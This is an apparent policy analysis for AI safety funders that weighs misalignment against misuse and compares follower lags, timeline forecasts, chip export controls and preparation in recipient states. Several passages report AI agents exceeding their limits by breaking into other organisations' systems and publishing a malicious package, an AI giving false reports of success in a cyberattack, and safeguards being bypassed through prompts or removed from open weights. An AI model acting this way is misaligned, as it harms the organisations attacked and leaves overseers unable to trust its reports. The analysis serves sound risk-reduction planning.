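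So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

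The trial also left out steps that would make a real attack harder, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But the participants were beginners, and a trained biologist might get far more help from the same model. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Newer models may also have made it out of date. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND reanalysed participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, contrast them with a 2026 model that chose the correct materials and method. Better advice could remove one obstacle and still leave the skilled manual work difficult. Only another laboratory trial can show how much difference better advice makes.

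Results on computer-based biology tasks already look quite different from those at the bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. AI agents can also increasingly run specialised design software for the user, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. This would let more people use such software and let experts test many more designs.

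In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude in a cyberattack campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and believed it worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Claude's output also included false reports of success, so the operators had to check its results.

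Those percentages are the company's own, and they describe a skilled group using a model from 2025. They don't show that a beginner could run the same campaign. The case also shows that the chances to intervene can be spread across many organisations. Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts because the attackers were using its servers, while each targeted organisation had to rely on its own defences.

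Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking ability, measure what a model could contribute to an attack. The July challenge at AISI used two of them, under conditions meant to resemble those of a capable human attacker. Good performance on a range shows that a model can find a way through a network under generous conditions, but not how people at a real target would respond. Their response can matter, as it did in July when a suspicious maintainer stopped the most serious attempt.

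Each new model can make range scores out of date, so a funder should record which model was used, when, and whether its filters were on. The same applies to GTG-1002 and the biology trial. All three probably understate what the best models of late 2026 could do without safeguards, though by an unknown amount.

### When the type of risk does not settle the place

Frontier states offer good opportunities to reduce misuse. A law that made American developers check customers or block dangerous biology requests would reduce misuse in Kenya and Brazil without any action by those governments. Limits on who may use the most capable hacking models work the same way. A funder can therefore think misuse is a larger danger than misalignment and still prefer to fund work in Washington.

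This protection weakens when a developer publishes a model's trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter this open-weight model, and the developer can't close an attacker's account. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those in the Hugging Face attack. It also warns in its technical report that attackers will deliberately build groups of agents like the one that formed by accident. OpenAI has a commercial interest in people worrying about open competitors, but its own incident makes the warning credible.

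Open-weight models spread the risk of misalignment too. Suppose a bank in Jakarta downloads one, adapts it to manage the bank's computers and gives it a task that can't be completed within the rules. The model might break into another company's systems to finish the task, even though nobody wanted an attack. The bank decides what the model may access and who monitors it, so Indonesia's banking regulator could do more about this case than an official in Washington.

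Recipient states can also limit the damage from agents that escape elsewhere. The malicious package that one of Anthropic's models published ran on 15 real systems before the public software registry's security tools removed it. Anthropic's models had also entered the systems of three organisations, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed. Better monitoring there would have helped against either a criminal or a misaligned agent. Spending on cyber defence should therefore count partly as spending on misalignment, and a table that assigns all of it to misuse will undervalue recipient states.

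Some serious harms, such as concentration of power, fit neither category. If the head of a government used obedient AI systems to spy on opponents and replace disloyal officials, the systems would be doing what their user wanted, so this would not be misalignment. It resembles misuse, but the person responsible might also control the regulator, the police and the developer's access rules, so courts, legislatures and limits on military or police use would matter more than checks on customers.

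Economic loss in states without frontier developers also fits poorly into either category. A country could lose jobs and tax revenue as its firms replaced local workers with AI services from California, even if nobody misused AI and every system worked as intended. Retraining, tax policy and bargaining over access would help more than safety tests. A funder focused on preventing mass deaths may reasonably leave out economic loss, but should say so, because officials in the affected countries may consider it their main AI problem.

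### Set a range and test the choice

A weight here means a share of the total expected harm that a funder wants to prevent. Weights measure harm rather than the number of incidents because a thousand small frauds may matter less than one pandemic. The funder should choose a low and a high weight for each of misalignment and misuse, and keep a separate category for harms that fit neither. Each case should go in only one category.

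Next to each range, the funder should write down what evidence would change it. A large laboratory trial with 2026 models should raise the weight on misuse if AI clearly helped participants finish, especially if they included trained biologists. It should lower that weight if AI clearly did not help. Unsanctioned attacks by AI agents in ordinary commercial use, with safeguards on, would raise the weight on misalignment more than attacks in another test with the filters off. That weight should fall if giving more capable models clear limits and solvable tasks reliably stopped such behaviour.

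The last step is to check whether the same grant is better across the whole range. The invented figures below compare two grants of equal cost.

| | Grant aimed at a frontier state | Grant in a recipient state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misalignment risk removed | 0.40% | 0.05% |
| Share of misuse risk removed | 0.20% | 0.40% |

The frontier grant has an advantage of 0.35 percentage points on misalignment, and the recipient grant has one of 0.20 points on misuse. They are equally good when the two advantages balance:

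weight on misalignment ÷ weight on misuse = 0.20 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.57

Suppose the funder gives 10 per cent of the weight to harms that neither grant affects, between 30 and 60 per cent to misalignment, and the rest to misuse. The two grants are equally good when misalignment gets about 33 per cent. The frontier grant is better at any higher weight, which covers almost the whole range, so the funder could stop arguing about the weights and examine the estimates in the table.

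A change in one of those estimates could easily change the answer. If attackers switched to open-weight models, the frontier grant might remove only 0.05 per cent of misuse risk instead of 0.20. The balance point would then rise to 45 per cent, the middle of the funder's range, and neither option would be clearly better. In this example, the choice depends as much on how long developers can keep control of dangerous capabilities as on which danger the funder fears more.

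## Compare the follower lag with the time available

The follower lag is the time between a dangerous capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming available from another developer or as a downloadable model. Most measurements from 2026 fall between four and eight months. A lag of that length can be a reason to concentrate on the United States and China or to prepare other countries sooner, depending on where the harm would start and how long preparation takes.

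### The argument for concentration

The case for concentrating on frontier states often rests on short timelines, the belief that extremely capable AI is only a few years away. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The events that decide whether AI causes a catastrophe will come soon.
2. Other states will still trail the frontier when those events come.
3. Governance programmes in other states take years to have an effect.
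4. Effort in those states will therefore arrive too late, or will concern systems that do not yet matter.

A funder who accepts all three premises can conclude that the money should go to Washington only if programmes in frontier states are also faster than those elsewhere. Some are, since a developer can tighten the monitoring of its own test agents within weeks. But a federal law or an agreement between the American and Chinese governments can also take years. The funder therefore needs to compare how long particular programmes would take to have an effect.

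The second premise is ambiguous because there are three different lags, and for some countries the premise is true of one lag and false of another. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. But a country can trail by years in building AI while its citizens use the newest American model the day it is released.

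### Three lags

The first lag ends when another developer trains an equally capable model. Among American companies it can be very short. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Google followed two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three models score 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6 respectively on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. These differences are well within the margins of error, so a safety rule that bound only one of the three companies would have gained almost no time.

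The second lag ends when anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. After that, the publisher no longer controls how people use it. A developer may publish a model's weights soon after launching it online. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 11 days later.

The third lag ends when a foreign user can reach the original model online. It is often zero, but a developer can lengthen it by restricting the release. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), gives the dates for one such case. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it on 7 April through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same estimated capability, came out on 9 June. Most users therefore waited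 for similar capability until about nine weeks after the restricted launch and, if the February version was the same model, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff had access.

Each lag matters for a different harm. The first lag determines how long one company, or the companies of one country, could act alone on safety without a rival overtaking them. A criminal who wants a model without filters or account checks usually has to wait until the second lag ends. An office in Nairobi can lose work to an AI service as soon as the third ends.

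### Measurements of the lag

In 2026, several bodies measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI used its index, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and, two months later, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for hacking.

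| Measured by | Open-weight models and tests | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available on each day, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability and hacking | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
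| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the re-estimates. This is a generous test, and Epoch gets a lag of six months if it instead requires the open model's central score to be higher.

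The gap in points suggests an even longer lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points. The same scores can thus give a lag of four, six or seven months.

The choice of tests matters as much. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included two that were not public, found a lag of about eight months. The model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved only 32 per cent of CAISI's hacking tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice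 as large as public benchmarks suggest, although its data were imperfect. A correction of that size would bring Epoch's estimate of four months close to CAISI's eight.

AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks and tested it on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the same attack than a model released seven months earlier that had not led the field, so its lag on that test was longer than AISI's headline range.

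It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed by July. Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four. CAISI's chart shows American models pulling away from Chinese ones, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap.

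Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models also conflict. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 finding by Bloomberg Intelligence, which based the 3% figure on LiveBench benchmark scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. That figure measures a gap in scores, not time, and very different models can get similar scores on a test that is easy for both.

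*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late November) reported that the lag could grow to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla had estimated in September. The reasons it gives are plausible. The American government has tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American developers have made it harder to train a rival model on their models' outputs. But the article doesn't explain how the nine-month figure was calculated. A funder could reasonably plan on a lag of six to eight months, then check whether they would make the same choice if it were four months or a year.

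All these measurements show how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. Someone preparing for today's best model needs to know how long followers will take to reach it, which the blogger scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. This gap can be much longer than the measured lag when the frontier has just made a large jump. Scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index, but that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The forecast has a plausible range of about nine to 14 months and extends a straight line from partly estimated scores.

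Government tests support the view that the April jump was hard to match. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which models had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program on any of the tasks, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

### Forecasts of different events

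Whether the argument's first premise holds depends on which event it refers to. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an automated coder will arrive. They wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from AI experts and from people with strong forecasting records. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions on a weaker and a stronger form of general AI.

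| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes several tests, including a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour version of that conversation and the assembly of a model car | October 2032 |
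| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The institute's superforecasters gave 2047, on the same condition. The panel put the chance of the event before 2100 at 80 per cent, so the answers imply roughly half of that, 40 per cent, by 2050 and an unconditional median some years later. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, which is a reason to give the 2050 date less weight.

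Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 arises because the two dates refer to differently defined events. An automated coder would speed up research inside a frontier developer and might lengthen the follower lag, but it would not by itself harm anyone in a recipient state. An AI that outperformed nearly all professionals could disrupt every country's economy. A funder who combined the date of the first event with the consequences of the second would greatly overstate the case for concentration.

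A programme that protects hospitals from hackers needs to be ready for a different event, when attackers can use a downloaded model to break into an ordinary network. This takes much narrower skills, some of which Kimi K3 already has. It completed The Last Ones by itself in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help once someone had given it initial access, though the test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

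### The chance that a programme is ready in time

A simple formula shows how much speed matters. If *m* is the median number of years until the event and *d* is the programme's payoff delay in years, then:

chance of being ready in time = 2^(−*d*/*m*)

The formula assumes that the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of the event in the next month is the same however long people have already waited. The probability that the event has not yet happened is then one half after *m* years and one quarter after 2*m* years.

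| Median wait | Ready in time with a 1-year delay | Ready in time with a 3-year delay | How much more the slower programme must achieve once ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.71 | 0.35 | 2 times as much |
| 6 years | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.26 times as much |
| 24 years | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.06 times as much |

Counting from late 2026, a two-year wait roughly fits the forecasts for an automated coder and for the weaker form of general AI. A six-year wait fits Metaculus's forecast for the stronger form, and a 24-year wait fits the expert panel's forecast. If the wait is two years, a three-year programme has to do twice as much good as a one-year programme to be equally valuable. If the wait is 24 years, it has to do only 6 per cent more, so the choice depends almost entirely on how much good each programme does.

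A funder who is unsure which median is right should average the probabilities rather than the medians. Suppose the funder thinks two years and 24 years are equally likely to be the right median. The three-year programme then has about a 0.64 chance of being ready, halfway between 0.35 and 0.92. Averaging the medians first gives 13 years and a 0.85 chance, which is far too optimistic because it gives little weight to the possibility of an early event.

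The constant monthly chance is the weakest part of the formula. AI progress accumulates, so an event that is very unlikely this month may be quite likely two years from now. If a forecaster is sure that the event will come between 18 and 30 months from now, with every date equally likely, the median is still two years, but a one-year programme is certain to be ready in time and a three-year programme is certain to be late. The formula gives them chances of 0.71 and 0.35 of being ready in time. It suits a forecaster who has little idea when the event will come better than one who expects it in a narrow period.

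The formula also treats readiness as all or nothing and gives no value to work finished after the event. A half-trained cyber team can still restore systems at some hospitals, and a team that finishes training after the first attack can help with the second. Payoff delays are uncertain too, and programmes often overrun. Finally, some work changes the date of the event. An agreement that slowed frontier training would increase *m* and give every other programme more time, but the formula omits this benefit unless the funder adds it.

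### How a short lag changes the argument

The main objection to concentration is that a lag of months gives recipient states very little time once the danger is visible. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. Suppose a country needs 18 months to train hospital security staff and replace old systems, and a downloadable model matches the frontier after seven months. To be ready in time, the country has to start 11 months before any frontier developer has the dangerous capability, so it can't wait for proof.

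A programme that protects against models that have already spread has extra time equal to the lag, so the exponent in the formula becomes −(*d* − *lag*)/*m*. With a two-year median and a seven-month lag, the chance of being ready rises from 0.35 to 0.43 for a three-year programme and from 0.71 to 0.87 for a one-year programme. The lag therefore helps recipient states, but slow programmes gain little from it.

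Attackers may not need much time after that. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the view of Papadatos, a critic of open release, that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. In an October 2026 test included in Epoch's list of findings on open-weight models, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A hospital that installs updates late is exposed for even longer.

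Low prices could also increase the number of attackers. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His argument is persuasive for a company with skilled engineers, but a clinic with no security staff would gain much less from the same model. That is a reason to pay for security staff at such clinics before the next model arrives.

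The objection also makes publishers of open-weight models a priority, because they set part of the lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said in August 2026 it would delay the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of six or seven months, but it shows that a publisher can choose to wait. If publishers' delays extended a seven-month lag to 14 months, the three-year programme's chance of being ready would rise from 0.43 to 0.53, and a one-year programme could start after the frontier event and still finish in time.

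Many of these publishers are Chinese, so a funder persuaded by the objection might move money from Washington to talks with developers in Beijing. Much of that money would still go to a frontier state. American rules on closed models would not be enough. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews do not so far appear to cover open models.

### When the lag favours each place

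The lag supports concentrating on frontier states most clearly when the harm would start inside a frontier developer. Recipient states can't prevent a company from losing control of an unreleased system, whether the lag is four months or 14. The same applies if an automated coder let one company advance so fast that its next few decisions mattered more than anything its followers did. In both cases, the funder should look for programmes that change a developer's internal practice within about a year. A slow bill in Congress could take effect too late, just as a slow programme in Nairobi could.

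The follower lag undermines the case for concentrating effort on frontier states when the harm comes from people who use AI after it has spread and when preparing for them takes longer than the lag. Most work to protect hospitals, banks and power grids meets both conditions. In these cases, short timelines are a reason to start sooner and to prefer the fastest useful measures, such as repairing known software flaws, over a new national agency that would open in three years.

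Some preparation takes less time than the lag, so a funder can hold back the money for it. If a team could install emergency updates in every public hospital within three months, it could wait until a frontier developer reported the dangerous capability, provided that the report came promptly and the money and staff were ready. A 12-month defence programme can't wait at present. If the lag grew to more than a year, the programme could wait too, and the funder could spend more on frontier states in the meantime.

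## Choose between control at the source and preparation in recipient states

Source control limits AI models and chips where companies make them, before they spread. Preparation helps the countries that receive them to prevent, withstand and recover from harm. A funder who prefers source control will spend mostly on work aimed at American and Chinese governments and companies, while one who prefers preparation will spend in many more countries. But the value of each depends on the other, because a control that delays a dangerous capability by six months does the most good where someone uses that time to prepare.

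### Four source controls and what escapes them

Under US chip export controls, a seller checks whether the destination or customer requires a licence before shipping an advanced chip. If so, it applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. The controls work best against the training of frontier models, which takes huge numbers of chips that few companies can make. They miss smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies design for themselves, although Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, judged Huawei to be at least one to two generations behind Nvidia. They also do little about someone who downloads a finished model and runs it on a few processors.

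Customer checks by cloud providers cover people who rent chips instead of buying them. The provider finds out who owns the customer and what the computing power is for, then refuses or reports suspicious requests. A customer can evade these checks by renting through an intermediary, dividing the work among several providers or finding a provider that doesn't do them.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group of vetted users and widens access later. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can watch how people use it and close accounts. But users can get past many safeguards with carefully written prompts, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Restricting access also loses most of its purpose once another developer offers an equally capable model to everyone.

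A developer can also withhold a model's weights (its trained parameters), but this works only while they stay secret. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request, according to Bernardi and colleagues. Once weights are public, a small team can often remove the model's safeguards cheaply.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its successor

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the spread of advanced chips worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the rule as a way to have the world's AI run on American technology and to keep adversaries from using advanced AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

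The rule put countries in three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy without limit. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, could expect BIS to refuse every application. Nearly all other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Yemen, were in the middle tier.

A middle-tier country could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which Harithas valued at roughly $1.25 billion. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, so most universities and hospitals could have bought what they wanted. A government that aligned its export controls with American ones could double its cap, and a company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. The cap limited total computing power, so it would have covered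 fewer chips of each new generation. Harithas calculated that 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips were equivalent to only 13,192 of its newer GB300s.

The rule also restricted transfers of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not restrict open-weight models. Harithas thought this would push countries that resented their caps towards open models, many of them Chinese. Harithas also thought that Poland and the Baltic states would feel slighted, and that a group of middle-tier countries might build AI systems that depended less on Washington. Nobody can check these predictions, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was formally rescinded 18 months later.

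Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security had relaxed its policy on China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published exactly a year after the Diffusion Rule, opened a way for some advanced chips to go there. It limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that American customers receive, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. A funder who had paid for three years of work on the earlier policy, which would have capped sales to Poland, would have had to start again.

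The Diffusion Rule's replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It focuses on Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Diffusion Rule let companies order more than twice that amount without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so the new threshold is equivalent to fewer than about 850 H100s.

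The rule also covers chips that a foreign data centre has already installed. If the operator starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs an American licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already do so have 90 days to get one. If an operator can't or won't identify its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation.

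According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sales to about 40 countries needed a licence before November. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS each month. The rule also removes the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, so a Brazilian university may now need a licence for a purchase that the Biden administration would have exempted. The controls on closed model weights have also been removed.

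It is unclear how much of this will last. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and Congress has not passed a bill that would give BIS authority over such rentals. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so advocates can try to influence the rule now with little effort.

The new rule also gives funders who favour source control less reason to spend their money in Washington. The rule's success depends on whether data centre staff in Johor or Jakarta can trace the owners of a shell company, and on whether their governments help or obstruct them. Training those staff might do more to make chip controls work than paying for another policy paper in Washington.

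### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used staged release to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to about 50 organisations, most of them American, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

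The early partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic figures in Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* gives the examples of 271 flaws in the Firefox browser and one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. These numbers come from the company that sells the model. They also measure flaws found, but a hospital is safer only after someone has written the repair and the hospital has installed it.

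In early June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, which brought the programme to more than 15 countries. Goel, in *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, passes on a list that the Financial Times obtained from people familiar with the matter:

| Kind of recipient | Reported in the June expansion |
|---|---|
| Countries in Asia and the Pacific | India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand |
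| Countries in Europe | France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden |
| Countries in the Americas | Canada |
| International bodies | NATO; ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency |
| Companies | Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, Okta, Euroclear, SWIFT, Intercontinental Exchange |

Officials told The Indian Express that the recipients in India included the national computer emergency team and the agency that protects critical infrastructure (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Both had asked for the model so they could look for weaknesses in banking and power systems.

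No country on the list is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, partly because of how Anthropic chooses partners. *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people at risk is a sensible way to decide whose code to check first, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But it will usually leave out a health ministry that serves ten million people and runs software written for it alone.

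The American government then suspended foreign nationals' access to the latest Mythos and Fable models, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026). *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled some access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June in response to an export control directive. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) found that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview version. ENISA lost its access within three weeks of joining the programme.

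By 27 June, with the ban still in force, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing had launched models that they presented as alternatives, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. The launches show how quickly companies will compete for customers whom an American order has cut off, although marketing doesn't prove that the models were as good. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest that Mythos Preview was hard to match that summer. Still, BIS has no authority over a model that a Beijing company trains and runs on its own chips.

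A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the American government's improvised reviews of new models are unlikely to make anyone reliably safer, because their standards are unknown and their legal authority is contested. It adds that the reviews may reward companies for good relations with officials. Reviews of public releases also miss what happens inside AI developers, and this year's most serious incident involving an AI agent began inside one.

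### What preparation consists of

Bernardi and colleagues group preparation measures by when they act. Some make harmful use harder or costlier, others stop an attempt from succeeding, and others limit the damage afterwards. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick employees into revealing passwords. A company can keep staff contact details private, train staff to recognise such emails, and let very few people open its most sensitive files. If the criminal still steals a weapons maker's documents, false papers planted among them can make the collection less useful to a foreign buyer.

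Patching, the repair of known software flaws, stops attacks that rely on those flaws. The software maker writes the repair, and each user then has to test and install it. The last step is often the slowest in a hospital, where staff can't easily switch off a machine that patients depend on. Money for recipient states can pay for an inventory of old systems, engineers to install updates, and replacements for equipment that its maker no longer supports.

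DNA synthesis screening acts earlier. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. They can then refuse or report the order. Screening doesn't depend on which AI model the customer used, so it still works after a model has spread. But a customer refused by one company can try another, perhaps in a country that doesn't require screening.

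Incident response begins once an attacker is inside a network. A trained team disconnects affected machines, restores services from backups and warns other possible targets. Institutions that can test AI models help with all of these measures by telling ministries what attackers will soon be able to do. Such institutions take time to build, as Japan's experience shows.

It is harder to say how much any of this reduces harm. Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's resilience by defining the outcome that matters, then choosing indicators from the chain of events that leads to a shock. For hospitals, the outcome might be days of lost treatment after an attack. Good indicators would be how long hospitals take to install an urgent repair and, in an unannounced exercise,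 to restore patient records. A funder can measure these times before a grant and again a year later, and they are better evidence than course attendance.

Climate finance is a rough comparison for splitting the budget. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 per cent of it goes to adaptation, with most of the rest going to cutting emissions. AI safety funders can't infer the right split from that figure, but a funder who spends 2 per cent on preparation should be able to explain why.

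### Using the time that controls buy

The case for preparation, as Bernardi and colleagues set it out in 2024, is based on the falling cost of training AI models. Their example is the language model GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing power to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had together trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government that tried to control everyone who could build such a model would have to monitor more organisations each year, including smaller ones.

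Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, developed the argument in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It distinguishes controls on whatever models are most advanced from controls on a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can find the few companies that build them. A fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to reproduce every year, so permanent control over it would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

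Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Inspectors at least had a physical bottleneck to monitor, because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine a bomb that needs less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

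Toner still sees a use for limited controls, which can lengthen the lag before followers catch up. She calls this lag an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Better forecasts can also lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier.

Control at the source and preparation in recipient states depend on each other. Suppose a dangerous hacking ability spreads seven months after a frontier developer first has it, and a country needs 12 months to protect its hospitals. If the country starts as soon as the developer has the ability, its hospitals are exposed for five months.

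| | No extra control | A control that adds 5 months | A control that adds 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country starts when the ability first appears | 5 months exposed | 0 | 0 |
| Country starts when the ability has spread | 12 months exposed | 12 | 12 |

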